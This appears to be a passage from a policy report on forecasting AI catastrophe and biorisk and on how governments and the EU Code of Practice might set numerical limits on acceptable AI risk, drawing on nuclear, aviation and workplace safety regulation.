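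Selection probably also widened the gap. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. The experts may have entered the field because they were already concerned, or become concerned as they learned about it, and the attendance figures are consistent with both explanations.

Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such catastrophes. One reason may be that both thought AI risk was underfunded, even though they disagreed about its probability.

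### Scoring the forecasts of AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
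| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single test of one belief than to four independent tests. The evidence therefore favours the experts by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 given by multiplying the ratios between the columns.

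Across all the settled questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may simply expect faster change in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts about AI more accurate.

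Forecasts made since then have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

This is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' low figures for 2030, which rested partly on an expectation of slow progress. It is weaker evidence about what advanced AI would do. Even when told to assume that AI could replace human labour by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%, and benchmark scores cannot show whether that was too low.

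### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the AI experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 between April and May 2026, and that superforecasters moved further. In May and June, the panel forecast the risk of catastrophe, again defined as the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. The last row gives forecasts the institute collected from four leading AI models in September.

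| Forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In 2022, experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The new figure is less than half that, although AI advanced faster than expected in between. The 2022 figure came from 30 AI experts and the later one from a different and broader panel, so the drop may reflect who answered and does not show that the danger halved.

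The institute found that a model had matched superforecasters on its standard forecasting test by July 2026. But the AI models are not an independent check either, because they have probably read the human forecasts. They also disagreed with one another, giving figures for 2050 that ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. The superforecasters had doubted in 2022 that AI would kill hundreds of millions of people, but they thought this smaller disaster likely, so their doubt was not simply complacency about AI.

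Both groups put the chance of this smaller disaster by 2031 at no more than 25%. The preceding sentence in the institute's summary assumes that the disaster eventually happens, and if this figure does too, the experts' overall estimate is about 16%. Saeri's panel gave 21.5% by 2030 for catastrophes from dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. Saeri's definition also includes harms to privacy and democracy, which could partly explain the panel's high estimate. Even so, the comparison suggests that the Delphi figures are too high, or that few of the panel's experts were thinking about deaths.

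### Forecasting an AI-enabled epidemic

A narrower question gives experts more to reason about. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the institute, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. They gave one estimate without new AI capabilities, one assuming several hypothetical capabilities, and one assuming those capabilities plus safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The last two columns below are calculated from the median expert's answers, assuming a constant rate and exactly 100,000 deaths per epidemic.

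| Condition | Annual risk | Chance over ten years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% | 300 |
| With the AI capabilities | 1.5% | 14.0% | 1,500 |
| With capabilities and safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% | 400 |

By these estimates, AI multiplies the risk by five, and the safeguards and screening together remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points it adds. This is more useful to a minister than a single probability of doom because it estimates a policy's effect, about 1,100 expected deaths avoided each year. But the experts judged the two measures together, and screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the figures don't show how much either measure would achieve alone.

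One of the hypothetical capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison and found that existing models already matched the team.

The 1.5% estimate may not hold now that a 2025 model can pass the test. A forecaster who pictured virologist-level AI in the 2030s probably also imagined other advanced technology alongside it, and may have thought the test harder to pass than it was. That forecaster could now reasonably decide that passing it is weaker evidence of real danger and choose a figure below 1.5%. The researchers would have to ask the same people again to find out.

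The historical record can't settle the baseline. Fifty years without such an epidemic would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual rate as high as 5.8%, and scientists disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory and so about whether there has been one. Ten more years without one would add little evidence, since the chance of that is 97% at the experts' baseline rate of 0.3% a year and 86% at their rate of 1.5% with the AI capabilities.

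### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested uplift directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use AI models or only the internet while attempting a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups should come from the AI or from chance, not from who chose to use it.

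The AI made no significant difference to completing the core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished them, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Pooling these, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI could therefore have slightly hindered people, had no effect, or more than doubled their success rate. So few people finished the core tasks that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a real doubling of the completion rate.

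The trial shows what novices could do in a laboratory with mid-2025 models much more reliably than the forecasts do. It weakens any estimate that relied on those models turning beginners into competent virologists. But it did not include trained scientists, who might gain more, and it could not cover the later steps of an attack or how many people would try. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4 and the number of attempts by 3.6, the risk would still rise about fivefold.

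The forecasts cover the whole path from intention to deaths, but every step relies on opinion. A trial like this could improve them if the institute asked its experts to predict the result beforehand. Experts who had expected a large difference would have reason to revise their estimates. The models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than those in the trial, so the trial needs repeating before anyone applies its result to current systems.

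### How the question changes the answer

The same survey answers can sound more or less alarming depending on which statistic is reported. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people, which also means that the median answer was below 5%.

Questions about scenarios are especially easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 to its panel and asked members to predict what share of panellists would later choose each scenario as the best match. Suppose someone is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 30% of the panel to call it rapid. That person should answer 30% for "rapid", even though they see almost no chance that most of the panel will choose it. The institute at first treated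 such answers as probabilities of the scenarios. Readers pointed out the problem while discussing the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its report.

Surveys could measure these effects by giving random halves of a panel different versions of a question. For example, one half could estimate the chance of a million deaths and the other half the chance of Saeri's full list of harms. Comparing the two estimates would show how much of a headline figure comes from deaths.

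### Does short-term skill carry over?

People often prefer estimates from superforecasters because of their record on questions that resolve within months. To test whether that skill matters for distant risks, the institute compared 2022 tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

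The skill may still carry over. Nearly all the participants were much better forecasters than the educated members of the public who answered the same questions, so the test compared good forecasters with very good ones. But the result does mean that a short-term record gives a government little help in choosing between a superforecaster who says 0.38% and an expert who says 3%.

Identifying the better of two forecasters takes far more questions when the events are rare. If events happen 80% of the time, and one forecaster always says 80% and the other 60%, about 33 independent questions are typically enough to favour the first by 20 to 1. If the true rate is 0.1% and the forecasters say 0.1% and 1%, it takes about 445, and no one has that many independent questions about the collapse of civilisation. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) acknowledges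 that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

Short-term scoring may even reward forecasters for always predicting no change, since they will score well until a catastrophe happens. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. AI forecasters raise the same difficulty. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes them as equal to or better than the best humans on traditional questions, but treats it as unsettled how far this success extends to other kinds of question.

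Forecasts of intermediate harms are a more practical test. The institute's experts predicted that losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI would reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. An expert who repeatedly misjudged how fast AI harms grow should be given less weight on longer-term estimates, although accurate predictions of such losses would not show that the expert understands loss of control. A government could begin scoring these forecasts in 2027.

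## Setting a limit on acceptable AI risk

The median biosecurity specialist estimated that, even with new safeguards on AI, the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people would be 0.4%. A minister who believed that estimate would still need a risk limit to decide whether the risk was too high. A risk limit is a stated level of probability or expected harm above which an activity is judged unacceptable. Regulators in other industries have used such limits for decades, and the European Union now asks AI developers to write something similar for themselves.

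### Workplaces, reactors and aircraft

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, explained its limits on risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards a risk as intolerable if it gives a worker more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a year. For members of the public, who did not choose the risk and are not paid to take it, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The HSE generally does not require further action to reduce risks below 1 in a million.

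Most industrial risks fall between those levels, where an employer must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a new valve would halve a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death for each of 100 people over 20 years, preventing 0.1 deaths on average. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000, so the employer should pay £250,000 for the valve but could refuse to pay £10 million. *Risk criteria* (2017), an article by the risk consultancy DNV, defends this graded approach by arguing that it is usually impractical to split risks simply into "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

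The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, instead based its 1986 safety goals on the risks people already live with. It decided that nuclear accidents should raise a nearby resident's risk of accidental death by no more than 0.1%. If other accidents kill about 1 in 2,000 people a year, the limit is 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC also aims for less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. These are goals for the industry, and a plant that misses one does not automatically have to close.

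Aviation regulators based their limit on the accident record. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators therefore allowed new designs one serious accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures could each destroy an aircraft and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each failure to one chance in a billion per flight hour. They also ruled that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks it is. An engineer can check compliance with that rule by reading the design, without relying on probability estimates.

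### A line through two points

A limit on each person's risk treats fifty separate deaths the same as one accident that kills fifty people. Regulators use a frequency-consequence curve to control large accidents. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents may kill at least that many people.

The HSE supplies one point. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if a single major industrial activity could cause one more often than once in 5,000 years. A second point requires a decision about how much rarer a larger accident must be. If ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, the second point is 500 deaths once in 50,000 years. On a chart where each step along either axis is a factor of ten, a straight line joins the two points:

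F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)ᵃ

Here N is the number of deaths, F is the highest tolerable frequency per year, and *a* is 1. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants use a steeper line, with *a* equal to 2, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times as rare.

| Deaths, at least | Limit per year if *a* = 1 | Limit per year if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
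| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 billion |

The biosecurity specialists' median answers imply that, even with safeguards and DNA screening, AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to the risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. That added risk, 1 in 1,000 a year, is 10,000 times the more lenient limit in the last row.

This comparison does not prove that the AI risk is intolerable. The HSE wrote its limit for one industrial activity, not for a technology used worldwide that might also help prevent epidemics. Extending the line from 50 deaths to 100,000 also goes far beyond its intended use. But the gap is so large that anyone who considers the AI risk acceptable should be able to explain why AI should be allowed to pose so much more risk than a chemical plant.

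### What the EU's code requires

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to developers of the most advanced models, those that pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's binding obligations.

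A developer that signs must identify the systemic risks from its model and write scenarios for each. It must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer then models each risk and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It compares the results with acceptance criteria it has already written down, and may go ahead with the model only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and repeat the assessment.

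For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include risk tiers. The developer must define these by what the model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Risk estimates are optional in the definition, so a tier could contain a number, such as a test score, without any probability of harm. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also allows estimates that aren't numerical, such as a rating of "moderate" or a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact.

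Developers also choose how much risk to accept. They must fix the tiers in advance, which CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers a safeguard against relaxing standards just before a release. Developers may still revise their frameworks, which weakens the safeguard, but they must log what changed and why, and send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. A developer that raised its tolerance shortly before a launch would therefore leave a dated record of the change.

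Another provision requires each developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It should be possible to check most of these forecasts within a few years, so the AI Office could score them and learn which developers habitually underestimate their own progress.

### A limit on capability or a limit on risk

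The large developers' frameworks mostly use capability thresholds. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI and Anthropic both had a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind came closer to setting a risk threshold by including help that would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it did not specify how much additional harm was too much.

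A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, while a risk limit applies to the harm likely to result. That harm also depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to cause harm and how well everyone else is protected. Suppose a developer offers a model to 50 vetted laboratories and later lets anyone download it. The model's capabilities have not changed, so it crosses no new capability threshold, but the risk could be far higher.

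Capability thresholds are popular because developers can test for them before a release. But somebody has to choose where to set them, and the phrase "significantly help" gives no reason to choose one level over another. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose using a risk limit to make that choice. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds for its decisions. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates too unreliable to be the direct basis for each release decision, but think they could play a larger role if they improve.

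In an invented example, a government allows AI to add at most 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a certain kind of attack. Analysts expect 10 groups a year to attempt one, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance of success without AI, so the existing risk is about 1 in 20,000 a year. Adding 1 in 10,000 makes it 3 in 20,000, so AI may at most triple each group's chance of success. If the government keeps half the allowance as a safety margin, AI may at most double it, and the developer can test in a laboratory whether its model stays within that limit.

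The test may still be inconclusive. In the 2026 trial with 153 novices, the plausible range for how much AI multiplied success on a typical task ran from 0.74 to 2.62. A threshold of 2 lies inside that range, so a developer could not have said with confidence whether the models exceeded it. The threshold would also need revising whenever the other inputs changed. If 20 groups made attempts instead of 10, a model that doubled each group's chance of success would add 1 in 10,000 to the risk, which is the whole allowance.

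The EU's code, published about a year after this proposal, lists Anderljung among its vice-chairs and adopted part of the idea. It requires developers to use capability tiers and to argue that the tiers keep the risk acceptable, but it doesn't require them to state a probability.

### What the Commons committee asked for

Britain has no equivalent of the code. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee wants the government to define both, and argues that ministers who answer to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept, with advice from researchers and industry.

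Even if ministers set a limit, several of the other gaps would make it hard to enforce. The government has no statutory right to examine a model before release, no independent check on developers' safety claims and no power to halt a deployment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Like much of British workplace law, this duty could work without a numerical limit, but a court or regulator would still have to decide how much prevention was enough.

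Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a first response on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for international agreement: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI must be a force for good. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

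None of the four guardrails includes a limit on acceptable risk. No test can show that human intervention will never fail, so to apply a requirement that people can always step in, officials would have to decide what failure rate they would accept. In the exchange reproduced in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, the Commons committee's chair, welcomed the principles as echoing the committee's report. The government's formal reply to a committee report is normally due within two months, in this case by mid-January 2027.

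Burnham told MPs in the same exchange that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A capability threshold for cyberattacks based on a steady number of attempts would already be out of date.

### Five developers under one limit

Suppose a government limits each developer to a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and five developers exactly meet the limit. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

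1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. Over ten years it is about 1 in 200. Every company has complied, but the public faces five times the risk that the limit seems to promise.

The answer depends on how the risks are related. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the five individual chances, so independent risks are already very close to the worst case. If the only danger were a single flaw common to all five models, the chance would fall to 1 in 10,000, but all five would then fail together.

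Risks also add up within a company. A model that just meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each of the EU's four compulsory risks could have a total risk of nearly 4 in 10,000, and five such models could have a combined risk of about 1 in 500. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* partly addresses this by requiring developers to judge a model's overall risk as well as each risk separately. But that judgement covers a single model, not the combined risk from all developers' models.

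The NRC's goal for core damage has the same property. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met it would have about one core-damage accident a century. Regulators can accept that rate because containment buildings should keep most such accidents from killing anyone, whereas an AI catastrophe, by definition, has already caused its harm.

Aviation regulators set a limit on total risk and then divided it. A government that wanted to keep the combined AI risk at 1 in 10,000 could give each of five developers a share of 1 in 50,000. If a sixth entered the market, each share would have to shrink to 1 in 60,000, and the first five would have to make their models safer. Equal shares might also be unfair to a company with most of the customers. Developers also can't recall models that anyone can download, so last year's release would still count against this year's share.

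No single country could manage such an allowance. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Britain could set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but those conditions would not cover an accident during training in California.

### Estimates made to pass

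A limit gives whoever estimates the risk a reason to want an answer below it. Suppose a developer first calculates an annual risk of 1 in 2,000, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. If the calculation multiplies five uncertain factors, the developer can meet the limit by lowering each one by 28%. The evidence on AI risk is so thin that each choice would look defensible, and the analysts might not notice that all their choices leaned the same way. Carlsmith's estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, even though he had no limit to meet.

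The space shuttle program shows how widely estimates of the same risk can differ. After *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers tended to put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Capability thresholds are subject to the same pressure. A developer can choose a test its model is likely to fail, or make little effort to bring out the model's full abilities. The EU's code calls for safety margins that allow for weak testing and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If a company's earlier estimates were ten times too low, a tenfold margin would be a reasonable start. The code also generally requires developers to give outside evaluators free access to their models after release,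 including the versions with the fewest safeguards. It forbids retaliation against evaluators who follow the rules.

Outside evaluation helps only if evaluators can publish their findings. Byrne said while questioning Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions protect real secrets, but a regulator would need the full text to judge whether these did.

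### When the limit is smaller than the error

Nobody could confirm from experience that a developer was meeting a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. By the formula for clean records, that would take almost 30,000 years without a catastrophe at 95% confidence, or 6,000 years if five similar developers pooled their records. Aircraft manufacturers can't test a new aircraft for a billion hours either, but they can test its parts. Airlines also fly tens of millions of hours a year, so regulators would soon notice if the accident rate exceeded the overall target of one per 10 million hours.

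With AI, developers would have to use the risk estimate itself to show compliance, and whether they meet the limit may depend on how the analyst summarises that estimate. Suppose an assessor thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 10,000, which just meets the limit. The mean is about 1 in 300, which is more than 30 times the limit. The NRC tells its staff to use means when they compare a plant with the safety goals. An AI limit would need a similar instruction, because otherwise developers would presumably report whichever figure met the limit.

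These objections are serious reasons not to use a numerical limit as a simple pass mark. They are weaker reasons not to have a limit at all, because a government that permits a release has accepted some level of risk whether or not it states one. In the invented example above, a company that releases a model known to double attackers' chances has accepted an added risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, even if it avoids criticism by never calculating or stating that figure.

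Errors also matter less when an estimate is far from the limit. Even if the specialists' epidemic forecast were a hundred times too high, AI's contribution would still be 100 times above the HSE's limit. To defend releasing a model with that much risk, a developer would have to argue for a different limit, and people outside the company could join that argument without being able to audit its risk model. A limit is least useful in close cases, where the estimate can't settle whether the risk is acceptable. The rules should specify in advance what happens in those cases. The EU's code effectively requires the developer to show that the risk is acceptable before going ahead. If a regulator instead had to prove that the risk was unacceptable, it could spend years arguing about method while the model stayed on sale.

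### Who should choose the number

Developers know most about their models, but they earn money from releasing them, and a company that sets a stricter limit than its rivals is at a competitive disadvantage. Many of the people who might die in an AI catastrophe have never used the product. The HSE's tenfold difference between workers and the public reflects the idea that people may accept a risk for themselves more readily than others may impose it on them. Similarly, large benefits to customers don't automatically justify endangering everyone else.

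Technical bodies are better placed to judge risk estimates than to choose the limit. The AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and wants to contribute expertise to shared standards. It could estimate how likely a safeguard is to fail and say how confident it is in that estimate. But its researchers have no more authority than other citizens to decide whether faster medical research justifies a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, because that is a question about values.

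That leaves elected governments, as the Commons committee argues. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also think regulators are ultimately best suited to define risk limits, although they want companies to start in the meantime. Governments have been reluctant to set such limits for other hazards. The European Commission dropped the question from its requests to countries because it was too political, but that is also why a parliament should answer it. Parliament could set the total acceptable risk, a regulator could turn it into capability thresholds, and outside evaluators could test models against them. For risks that cross borders, the total would have to come from an international agreement. Burnham hopes to negotiate one on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.
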